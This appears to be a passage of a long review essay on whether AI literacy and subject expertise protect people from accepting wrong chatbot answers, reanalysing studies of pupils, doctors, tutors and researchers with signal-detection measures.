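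Lack of time could have a similar effect, because even experts need time to compare an answer with what they know. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. The extra time may have helped them find the errors, or they may have spent it confirming errors they had already found. Scientific American reports that some participants in a Boston University study said time limits made them check the AI's answers less often. That is only their own explanation, and a proper test would give experts the same wrong answers under generous and tight deadlines.

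An expert also needs something to check the answer against. A radiologist with both the scan and the chatbot's report can compare them, but one with only the report can at best notice that it contradicts itself or sounds medically implausible. Similarly, noticing the missing declaration in the Bloomberg Law example required the records of that case, not just knowledge of the law.

One practical response is to include the records in the AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps courts decide debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The assistant supports each recommendation with quotations and tables from the case filings. Law students who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students who worked without it. The study didn't compare it with an assistant that left out the evidence, so the results can't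 show how much the quotations helped or whether they made wrong recommendations easier to reject.

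## Whether lessons about language models sharpen judgement or only lower trust

When an assistant quotes the court file, people can check its answer against the quotation. Most chatbot users have nothing to check against, and schools and employers usually offer them a lesson or a warning. If the lesson or warning only lowers their trust, they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

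### A short text for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson of this kind by randomly assigning 36 final-year pupils from Estonian secondary schools to read one of two texts. The 17 pupils in the control group read a short introduction to ChatGPT's strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction, followed by a longer part that explained how ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed the mistakes it makes with screenshots of real examples, and described how to write a good prompt and check an answer. The extra reading took a little under three and a half minutes on average.

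Each pupil then worked through eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for younger pupils. Below each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. They could use that solution or reject it and choose from four other answers.

Puppart and Aru chose mistakes that ChatGPT had actually made, ones that looked trustworthy at first but that a careful reader could catch. In one puzzle, pupils had to find the heaviest of five objects, and ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of minus 200 grams. Even so, 19 of the 36 pupils used its answer.

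Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Puppart and Aru report for each group:

| | Lesson | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 63.2% (48 of 76) | 80.9% (55 of 68) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% (37 of 76) | 55.9% (38 of 68) |

The lesson group accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. (Puppart and Aru give p = 0.236, which seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.47.) The 18-point difference in right suggestions accepted was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

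These rates are enough to estimate discrimination and the acceptance threshold. For the lesson group, z(0.632) is 0.336 and z(0.487) is −0.033, so

d' = 0.336 − (−0.033) = 0.37

c = −(0.336 − 0.033) / 2 = −0.15

For the control group, z(0.809) is 0.874 and z(0.559) is 0.148, so

d' = 0.874 − 0.148 = 0.73

c = −(0.874 + 0.148) / 2 = −0.51

The higher c in the lesson group means these pupils were less inclined to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. If the lesson had sharpened their judgement, their d' should also have been higher, but it was about half that of the control group.

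The results don't establish that the lesson made pupils worse at spotting errors. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the control group's lead in d' between −0.25 and 0.96, so there may be no real difference. It puts the difference in c between 0.06 and 0.66, which is better evidence that the threshold moved.

Both values of d' are also approximate because they come from pooled rates. Suppose one pupil accepts 90% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, while a more cautious pupil accepts 50% and 10%. Each has a d' of 1.28, but their combined rates of 70% and 30% give a d' of 1.05. Pooling can therefore make a group look worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than its members are. Each pupil saw only four suggestions of each kind, which is too few to calculate a reliable d' for each pupil instead.

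Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT's advice, since that should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance fell a little. If the lesson had made pupils this much more reluctant to accept suggestions (c) and left their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones (d') at the control group's level, they would have accepted about 70% of right suggestions and 42% of wrong ones. The actual figures were 63% and 49%, and chance could explain the difference, so general wariness still seems the simplest explanation.

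That wariness would be a disadvantage with a more accurate chatbot. At these acceptance rates, if ChatGPT were right 90 times in 100, pupils who had read the lesson would misjudge about 38 of every 100 answers, compared with 23 for the control group.

Rejecting a wrong suggestion didn't help pupils much either. They rejected 69 and then found the right answer in only 22 cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. Many of them apparently could not solve the puzzles, so the lesson may have given them doubts they had no good way to resolve.

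Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions (a correlation of −0.41), and Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking. But pupils who took longer over the right suggestions also rejected more of them (0.35). The slower pupils seem to have been warier of suggestions in general rather than better at spotting wrong ones, though some may have spent the time trying to solve the puzzle themselves.

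Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text. This should have favoured the lesson, because it removed the least attentive readers from that group but not from the control group. But diligent pupils may also like to work things out for themselves, which could be why they rejected some correct suggestions.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is even shorter than this lesson, and it may not change people's threshold at all. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people advice that they said came from an AI image classifier but had actually prepared themselves. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated.

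Participants first did the task alone, then with AI advice in a second session. Peters and Scharlau told all of them that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told about half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it, adding that human intuition was a useful guide to possible errors. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell steadily to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

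The call for caution made almost no difference. Participants who received it accepted 85.1% of the right advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the others. These rates give a d' of 1.19 with the call for caution and 1.17 without it, and a c of −0.45 and −0.49. (Peters and Scharlau also report values of d', but theirs measure how well people sorted the images.)

Advice improved both groups' sorting, and the improvement was only slightly smaller for those told to be cautious, at 0.85 compared with 0.89 on Peters and Scharlau's measure. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. TRR 318, the research centre at Paderborn University behind the study, therefore overstates the result when it says that calling for scepticism tends to worsen performance.

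Participants' trust ratings fell when the advice got worse and did not recover when it improved, but their performance and their own ratings of how much they used the advice returned to earlier levels. A person can therefore report less trust in an AI and go on using its answers much as before. This is a reason for caution about Ayre and colleagues' animation, which lowered trust in ChatGPT in a trial that did not test whether people accepted its answers.

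Warnings seem to help in some cases. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with a simulated AI that helped people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The AI always made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions after reading that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes in later cases, when they no longer had its advice.

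These warnings may have worked because the AI's answers were easy to check. To diagnose a sample, people only had to see whether it contained more dark cells or more light ones, so anyone who doubted the AI could look again. Peters and Scharlau's participants had a harder task. When they worked alone, they were right on only about two thirds of the images that later came with wrong advice. Even on the easier task, people in the third experiment who had read the warning made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without it.

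How long people see a warning could also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave theirs once, before the task, and suggest that a disclaimer that stays on the screen might work better. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on a language model for logical reasoning questions, which suggests that such warnings can do some good.

### Overestimating one's own score

Some researchers suspect that AI literacy can make people overconfident. The main evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT with ChatGPT's help and then estimated how many they had got right. The second study had 452 people, 207 of whom worked without AI, and offered a bonus for an accurate estimate.

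| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT users and people who worked without it both clearly overestimated their scores, by about the same amount. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 2026 experiment with 704 people, however, participants on average underestimated their scores on a short final test, whether or not they had used AI.

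Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own scores less accurately. The link held for technical understanding, one of the three parts of their questionnaire, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, which account for about 4% of the differences in how far people overestimated. These correlations can't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence, though a quote from Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* suggests that it does: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

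Misjudging one's own score is also different from accepting a wrong answer. Suppose two people each accept the same seven wrong answers from ChatGPT and get the other 13 questions right. One thinks she scored 13 and the other thinks he scored 18. Only he is overconfident, but they over-relied on ChatGPT equally. Overconfidence could still lead to over-reliance later, because someone who thinks the work is going well has less reason to check it.

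Technical understanding had almost no correlation with actual scores (−0.06 and −0.04). If it had led people to accept many more wrong answers, they should have scored lower. But a total score may not reveal a change in how readily people accept answers, because someone who rejects more wrong answers and more right ones may end up with the same total.

In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether people felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which comes closer to measuring discrimination. People who rated their technical understanding higher were somewhat worse at this (a correlation of −0.21). The first study found a weaker link in the same direction that could be due to chance. Both correlations concern people's final answers, which may not have been ChatGPT's.

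### Rating oneself and taking a test

All of these findings about AI literacy rely on people's ratings of themselves, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge. People who rate themselves generously on everything will report both high AI literacy and a high test score. That alone could produce the correlation between AI literacy and overconfidence, whatever people know about AI.

Self-ratings can be almost unrelated to tested knowledge. In *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) gave 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, such as what a token is and what to do with an AI summary of a research paper. The students also rated their own skills. They answered 58% of the questions correctly on average, but their ratings barely predicted their scores (r = 0.07). The three correlations pooled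 in *Beyond AI Literacy* were similarly weak.

Students with more experience of using AI rated themselves higher than the others did (68% of the maximum compared with 60%) but did slightly worse on the test (55% right compared with 60%). The difference in test scores is only about half a question, but the result doesn't support the idea that people learn how chatbots work simply by using them.

The test's questions were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect), which can hide a real relationship. But the standard correction for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.11. The two measures also covered different things. One self-rating asked whether students could tell smart devices from other devices, which has little to do with knowing what a token is, so a student could rate that skill accurately and still fail the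 test.

So there is little reason to think that *tested* knowledge of AI makes people overconfident. Puppart and Aru did not test what their pupils had learned. Pupils who had read the lesson said they had learned more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly more about its limitations, even though these took up much of the text. Puppart and Aru suggest that the pupils may already have known about the limitations. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people first learn that chatbots make mistakes.

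### Why the French workshop may have done better

In the French school described earlier, pupils who took a two-hour workshop asked more follow-up questions and scored slightly higher than pupils who did not. The workshop was about 35 times as long as the Estonian lesson, which may explain the different results, but a short lesson is not bound to fail. Puppart and Aru cite two short texts that worked, both with simulated AI systems rather than a chatbot. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Chiang and Yin's brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance.

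Practice could matter more than the length of the lesson. The French pupils practised testing and revising prompts, while the Estonian pupils only read about how to write them. Reading did not noticeably change how the Estonian pupils worked, since they spent about as long on each decision as the control group. But no study here compared practice with reading the same material, so the benefit of practice is a guess.

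The kind of error seems a better explanation. In the French test, the faults came mostly from prompts that left out important information. Pupils had learned what a good prompt contains, and could use this to tell which prompts to accept and which needed work. The Estonian pupils had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, but all eight of their puzzles involved mathematics or logic, so remembering the lesson gave them as much reason to doubt the four right suggestions as the four wrong ones. They had also read that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable, which gave them even less idea where to look.

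When all the questions are of one kind, a lesson about where chatbots fail can do little more than change how readily people accept the answers. The Estonian lesson might have looked more useful with better-chosen tasks, such as a mix of translations that ChatGPT does well and puzzles that it often gets wrong.

The French pupils could also act on their doubts by asking the chatbot another question and writing a better answer, whereas the Estonian pupils had only a screenshot. The Estonian pupils' lesson advised them to rephrase a question, ask for the reasoning and look for other sources, but they couldn't do the first two in the experiment. People who can't investigate a doubtful answer have to accept or reject it, so general wariness is likely to make them reject more answers, both correct and wrong.

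The two studies measured different things, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Puppart and Aru counted how often pupils accepted wrong suggestions, while the French researchers measured follow-up questions and final scores. The workshop group in the French study was not clearly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. The workshop pupils may also have been stronger to begin with, since the researchers did not assign them at random.

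An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving the Estonian text to two groups of pupils, one that can question ChatGPT and one that sees only its first answer. If the text helped only the pupils who could ask questions, that would mean it failed in Estonia in large part because pupils there had no way to investigate.

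## What happens when the same people have both kinds of knowledge

If the lesson made an Estonian pupil who was good at mathematics doubt one of ChatGPT's solutions, the pupil could have checked it by solving the puzzle. People may need both kinds of knowledge, or plenty of one may make up for a lack of the other.

The benefit of having both kinds of knowledge depends on whether catching an error takes both or just one. As a made-up example, suppose AI literacy raises the chance that a person doubts a wrong answer from 30% to 80%, and subject knowledge raises the chance that they can then see it is wrong, also from 30% to 80%. If catching an error takes both steps, someone with both kinds of knowledge catches 64% of wrong answers, while someone with only one kind catches 24%. If instead each kind gives an independent chance of catching the error, again 80% for people who have it and 30% for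 people who don't, someone with both catches 96% and someone with only one catches 86%.

Few studies measure both kinds of knowledge in the same people. Kaufman and Murali came close, but they asked programmers about their use of language models, not their understanding of them.

### Saving energy at home with GPT-4o

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) set out to compare subject expertise and AI literacy directly. They asked 85 people to imagine owning a particular house in Austin and to find five behaviour changes that would lower its energy bill. The researchers uploaded data on the house's appliances to GPT-4o, and participants could discuss it with the model for as long as they liked.

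Participants had rated their own subject knowledge and AI literacy beforehand. The subject knowledge questions included whether they were responsible for their utility bills and how well they understood home energy use. The AI literacy questions covered how often and how long they had used tools like ChatGPT and how expert they felt. Jung and colleagues split participants at the median on each scale, forming four groups.

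The groups wrote prompts of similar length, had conversations of similar length and questioned GPT-4o's suggestions about equally often. Only one measure differed significantly between them (p = 0.037). This was the share of five target appliances that participants identified, where the targets came from the researchers' own analysis of the house:

| | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
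| Low subject knowledge | 69% (28 people) | 77% (24 people) |
| High subject knowledge | 63% (12 people) | 76% (21 people) |

People who rated their AI literacy highly did better on this measure (p = 0.009), while subject knowledge made no clear difference (p = 0.446). One passage in the paper gives the opposite result, that people with low AI literacy identified more appliances, and offers an explanation. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper's table and conclusion contradict it.

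The advantage is small, a little under half an appliance out of five, and could be due to chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone produces one false positive on average and at least one 64% of the time. The paper's abstract mentions 20 measures, but its results list 24, which raises the 64% to 71%. These figures are only a guide because the measures overlap. A standard correction for 24 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, and both 0.037 and 0.009 are well above that.

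The choice of target appliances is debatable too. Jung and colleagues included the dishwasher, whose savings potential they rated low to moderate, but left out the washing machine, which they rated moderate. A participant who sensibly suggested running the washing machine at a cheaper time got no credit for it.

Jung and colleagues take the many similarities between the groups to suggest that language models even out differences in expertise. That is possible, but the study was too small to establish it. By a rough calculation, comparing the 33 people who rated their subject knowledge highly with the other 52 would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. That is about half an appliance on the appliance measure, so the study could have missed a benefit from subject knowledge as large as the apparent one from AI literacy.

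More importantly, the experiment hardly tests whether either kind of knowledge protects people from wrong answers. The researchers planted no errors and did not count how often people accepted bad advice. GPT-4o did all the calculations, and participants could not inspect the raw data, so even an energy expert had little to check its claims against. More than 94% of participants identified savings on air conditioning and the pool pump, probably because GPT-4o found these easily.

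The paper describes three of the conversations, which are more informative about errors than the averages. One participant, who scored high on AI literacy but low on subject knowledge, asked for prices, savings per appliance and yearly projections, but never noticed that GPT-4o's recommendations did not fit its own analysis of the data. This participant matched only 20% of the researchers' solutions. Another, who scored high on both, matched all of them. This second participant rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as infeasible, asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water, and proposed ceiling fans.

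We would expect this if AI literacy helps people ask questions but they need subject knowledge to judge the replies. However, Jung and colleagues picked these cases for contrast, and the remaining one does not fit the pattern. A participant who scored low on both kinds of knowledge wrote two short prompts, questioned nothing and still matched 80% of the solutions, because GPT-4o happened to do well.

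Jung and colleagues conclude that AI literacy can partly make up for missing subject knowledge. People with only AI literacy identified as many appliances as people with both, but nothing in their conversations explains how. Their prompts were not significantly longer, and they were no more likely to state constraints or evaluate GPT-4o's proposals.

The self-ratings are a further problem. Jung and colleagues defend them because people's beliefs about their own skills shape how they approach an AI. That is a good reason to use self-ratings in a study of behavior, but people need actual knowledge to recognize a wrong answer. If these ratings were as uninformative as those from the engineering students in Das and colleagues' study, the "high" and "low" groups may have had similar knowledge of AI.

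### Doctors with AI training and planted errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan comes much closer to testing whether having both kinds of knowledge protects people from wrong answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. It was about ten times as long as the French workshop, and its students already had medical degrees.

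Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, as well as ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

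Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The reasoning score in the table covers the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

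These averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors who received flawed advice scored about 62% on the cases with errors, on both measures. The errors would then have cost them about 23 points in reasoning and 29 points in first-choice diagnoses. (The adjusted differences imply somewhat larger losses.)

Even this probably understates the effect on doctors who read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the errors, first-choice diagnostic accuracy would have fallen by around 40 points among those who saw them.

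Medical knowledge and 20 hours of AI training, even together, were not enough to keep flawed advice from affecting these doctors' diagnoses. Nobody knows whether the training reduced this effect, because every doctor in the trial had taken such a course. If untrained doctors had lost 45 points on the flawed cases, for example, instead of the 29 that these doctors lost, the training would have prevented about a third of the loss.

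The same goes for medical knowledge. These doctors still gave the right diagnosis in about six out of ten flawed cases, and people who had taken the AI course without studying medicine would probably have done so in far fewer. Measuring what each kind of knowledge contributes would require testing people who have only one kind and people who have neither.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to automation bias. But as in the breast imaging experiment, nobody worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore have arisen because the doctors given flawed advice missed out on help that the other group received, rather than because the flawed advice led them to abandon right answers.

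An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited doctors who had received AI training. Those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, while those who could also consult a language model scored 71.4%. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the two trials' scores are not directly comparable. But if the doctors in the later trial would also have scored about 43% without a language model, their 62% on the flawed cases would still be an improvement. Most of the harm would then come from the help they missed rather than from good diagnoses they abandoned.

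In the earlier trial, the language model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who had access to it. Doctors with both kinds of knowledge apparently left good advice unused. Some may have rejected it, which would be under-reliance. Others may have written less than the model, which would lower their scores because this kind of scoring gives points for setting out the evidence and the next steps.

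In the earlier trial, a language model helped doctors who had received the training. Both groups had received it, so untrained doctors might have gained just as much. The result therefore can't support the abstract's claim of a "critical need for AI education".

### A traffic light next to the answer

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to improve doctors' results without further training. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's advice contained planted errors in three of the cases.

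Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard test for language models. They were also shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three estimates, each from a different family of language models.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher in diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues were assigned at random, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the result. The cues evidently supplied part of what the doctors still lacked after a medical degree and a course on AI. Perhaps the doctors could recognise many of the errors but did not know which answers to check more closely.

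Doctors who saw a red light may have gone back to the patient's symptoms and found the error, or they may have simply dropped the answer because of the light, which would only move their trust from one AI system to three others. The overall score covers all six cases, so it can't show which happened, or whether the improvement came from the flawed cases at all. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so on its own it could only change how readily a doctor accepts advice in general.

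This method probably works better on planted errors than it would on ChatGPT's own. The researchers put the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT gets a diagnosis wrong by itself, perhaps because the case is unusual, other models may well get it wrong too and show a green light.

### Invented references in AI research

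Some published papers by researchers who study language models cite works that don't exist. These researchers should be well placed to catch false references, since they know their subject, know that chatbots invent references, and can look one up in less time than it takes to diagnose a patient.

The best count of papers with non-existent references is in *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which covers 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Software flagged references that did not match any entry in several databases, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. They confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At the most recent conference, the share was 3.7%.

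There is a similar count for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, about 1% of those examined. Three to five reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it. The count comes from GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated text, so it is not independent. Sakai and colleagues' work supports the general finding, but it covers other conferences and so can't confirm the NeurIPS figure.

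Counts that rely on software alone can be badly wrong. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) could not trace 17% of the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI. However, İlter classified 78.5% of these untraceable references as real papers whose details the software had garbled. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the references, looked like pure inventions. Similarly, only one in ten of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged contained a non-existent reference.

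Even among the references that people have checked by hand, some are not cases of over-reliance on a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may have copied some from Google Scholar or reference-management software. They also counted a reference as non-existent if a similar paper existed but at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. But the number of affected papers rose almost fourteenfold in a year, so ordinary carelessness is probably not the main cause.

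These papers show that people who know both the subject and the tool don't always check its output. Like the court filings, the papers leave out invented references that people caught in time, so they can't show how well knowledge protects against them. Subject knowledge also has limits, because researchers know the main papers in their field but not every paper on every topic they mention in passing. Sakai and colleagues think that only readers whose expertise closely matches the cited work are likely to notice an invented reference unaided.

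A much larger study gives some indication that experience helps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in many fields. The share they could not match to any real work was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they used the increase to estimate how many references language models had invented. In many fields, the last author listed on a paper is the most senior. On the preprint site arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published about 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers.

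Zhao and colleagues suggest that experienced researchers may recognise false references more easily. But they also cite earlier work finding that younger researchers were more likely to use language models, and people who use these models more will have more false references to catch.

The figures for whole fields are just as hard to interpret. Invented references are especially common in computer science, where authors should understand language models better than most. But computer scientists also seem to write with these models more than researchers in most other fields, so the high figure may not count against AI literacy. If they take five times as many references from chatbots, they could remove a larger share of the invented ones and still publish more of them.

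## What the study designs can show about why knowledge protects

Senior researchers may publish fewer invented references because they recognise them, because they distrust chatbots, or because they rarely use them. Most of the evidence on subject expertise and AI literacy leaves similar doubts about the cause, and what to teach depends on the cause. Teaching other people some medicine should protect them if doctors resist wrong diagnoses because they know medicine, but it would do much less if doctors resist because they are used to answering for their patients' safety.

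### Four explanations and what each predicts

People who know more about a subject may check a chatbot's answers against what they know. If so, a doctor should resist wrong answers about medicine but not about tax, and should resist them best on the kinds of question she would get right alone.

They may instead be generally wary of AI. Then they should reject more right answers as well, in any subject.

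They may also be more confident, and so keep their first answer whether or not it was right. Like wariness, this makes them reject some good advice. But a confident person should still take advice on a question they have no idea how to answer, while a wary person would hesitate even then. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which argues that an illusion of competence can stop people relying on AI appropriately, helps to test this explanation by separating cases where people start out right and receive wrong advice from cases where they start out wrong and receive right advice. Confident people should keep their first answer in both.

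Knowledgeable users may instead just make more effort. If so, their advantage should shrink once everyone spends the same time and does the same checks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* shows how much the effort of checking can matter. Participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and some of them also saw its path through the maze highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy and medium ones. Following a highlighted path takes far less work than solving a hard maze, so this is what we would expect if people skip checks that take too much effort.

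| Explanation | Right AI answers | Questions outside the subject | Equal time and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking content | accepted at least as often | little protection | protection remains |
| General wariness | rejected more often | protection remains | protection remains |
| Confidence | rejected more often when the person starts out wrong | protection only where the person feels sure | protection remains |
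| Effort | accepted at least as often | protection if the person can check | protection shrinks |

The column on other subjects has to be interpreted differently for AI literacy, because someone who has learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong should be protected on those questions in every subject, but hardly at all on other kinds.

Several of the explanations can be true of the same person. A doctor's knowledge lets her check a diagnosis quickly, so she may check more of them, and her protection would then come partly from knowledge and partly from effort.

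### Comparing experts with novices

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment platform judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. Everybody first completed a short training module. They then judged some responses alone and others with GPT-4's verdict, which was right for 16 responses out of every 20. These are the results when participants saw the verdict without an explanation, with d' and c calculated from the acceptance rates:

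| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right AI verdicts accepted | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| d' | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| c | −0.62 | −0.90 |
| Right with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors over-relied less, but they were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones (their d' was no higher). They were less willing to accept verdicts of either kind. They don't seem to have been checking the content, and they had little extra knowledge to check it with, since when working on their own they did no better than the others.

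The tutors may have been protected by scepticism or by faith in their own expertise, and Chen and colleagues mention both. The study can't separate the two explanations. That would require knowing what each person thought of a response before seeing GPT-4's verdict on it, but participants judged different responses with and without the AI. It is also unclear whether tutoring experience made the difference. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the other participants 39, so age could have played a part.

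Which group scores higher also depends on how often the AI's verdicts are wrong. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, and the non-tutors scored higher, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.097). If the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time, as it is in many experiments, the tutors would have scored higher with acceptance rates unchanged.

The order of the errors matters too. Nourani, King and Ragan kept their image classifier's accuracy constant and varied only whether its errors came at the start or the end, which changed how far experts trusted it. Chen and colleagues made the AI right on the first five tasks so that participants would not lose confidence in it.

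Xu and colleagues compared medical students with physicians on the same task, but the students were about six years younger on average and had not yet practised as doctors. Statistical adjustment can roughly account for age, but it is much harder to adjust for years of responsibility for patients, because nearly all the physicians have had that experience and few of the students can have.

Low unaided accuracy causes a further problem, which giving both groups the same task doesn't remove. White and Elbourne, in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, warn that with yes-or-no outcomes, whether two groups seem to respond differently can depend on the measure. Suppose wrong advice lowers lay people's accuracy from 70% to 50% and physicians' accuracy on a harder task from 12% to 6%. The physicians seem better protected if we compare percentage points, because they lose 6 and the lay people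 lose 20. They seem worse protected if we compare the share of right answers lost, which is half for the physicians and 29% for the lay people. The odds of a right answer fall by a little over half in both groups, which suggests hardly any difference. Measuring how often each group adopts the AI's wrong answer would avoid much of this problem.

### Correlating AI literacy with behaviour

Expertise takes years to acquire, so researchers usually have to compare people who already have it with people who don't. Many studies treat AI literacy the same way. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* measured students' AI literacy with a questionnaire and related it to how they used language models. According to the paper, literacy predicts the type of reliance because more literate students put their effort into verifying and evaluating the model's text.

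Knowing about AI may lead students to check a chatbot's answers, but the two would also be correlated if checking led to the knowledge. Students who check answers find mistakes in them, and so learn where chatbots fail. Conscientious students may also be more likely both to read about AI and to check their sources, even if the reading doesn't affect the checking.

General ability could also produce a correlation between AI literacy and resisting wrong answers. If ability correlated at 0.4 with each, and literacy itself had no effect, the two would still correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Fernandes and colleagues found correlations not much larger than that, about 0.2, between self-rated technical understanding and overestimating one's own score. Researchers can adjust for measured ability, but a two-minute reasoning test measures it imperfectly, and whatever the test misses will still look like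 an effect of literacy.

A correlational study can still narrow down the explanations if it records responses to right and wrong answers separately. If AI-literate participants reject more of the right answers as well as more of the wrong ones, at least part of their resistance is wariness, whatever its cause. A general measure of how dependent students are on a chatbot can't show even this, because it doesn't record whether the chatbot was right.

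### Randomly assigning a lesson

When researchers randomly assign people to get a lesson or not, the two groups should be about equal in ability and conscientiousness, at least if the groups are large. Any later difference between them is then probably an effect of the lesson. If the study also includes both right and wrong answers, it can distinguish better judgement from a change in how readily people accept answers. Puppart and Aru's small experiment had both features, so it is more informative about wariness than many larger studies.

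*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used the same method to study how an AI presents its advice. Participants followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice with one interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with a richer one. Between the two, d' rises only from 0.31 to 0.38, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. The richer interface therefore mostly made people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, which would look like an improvement if only right advice were measured.

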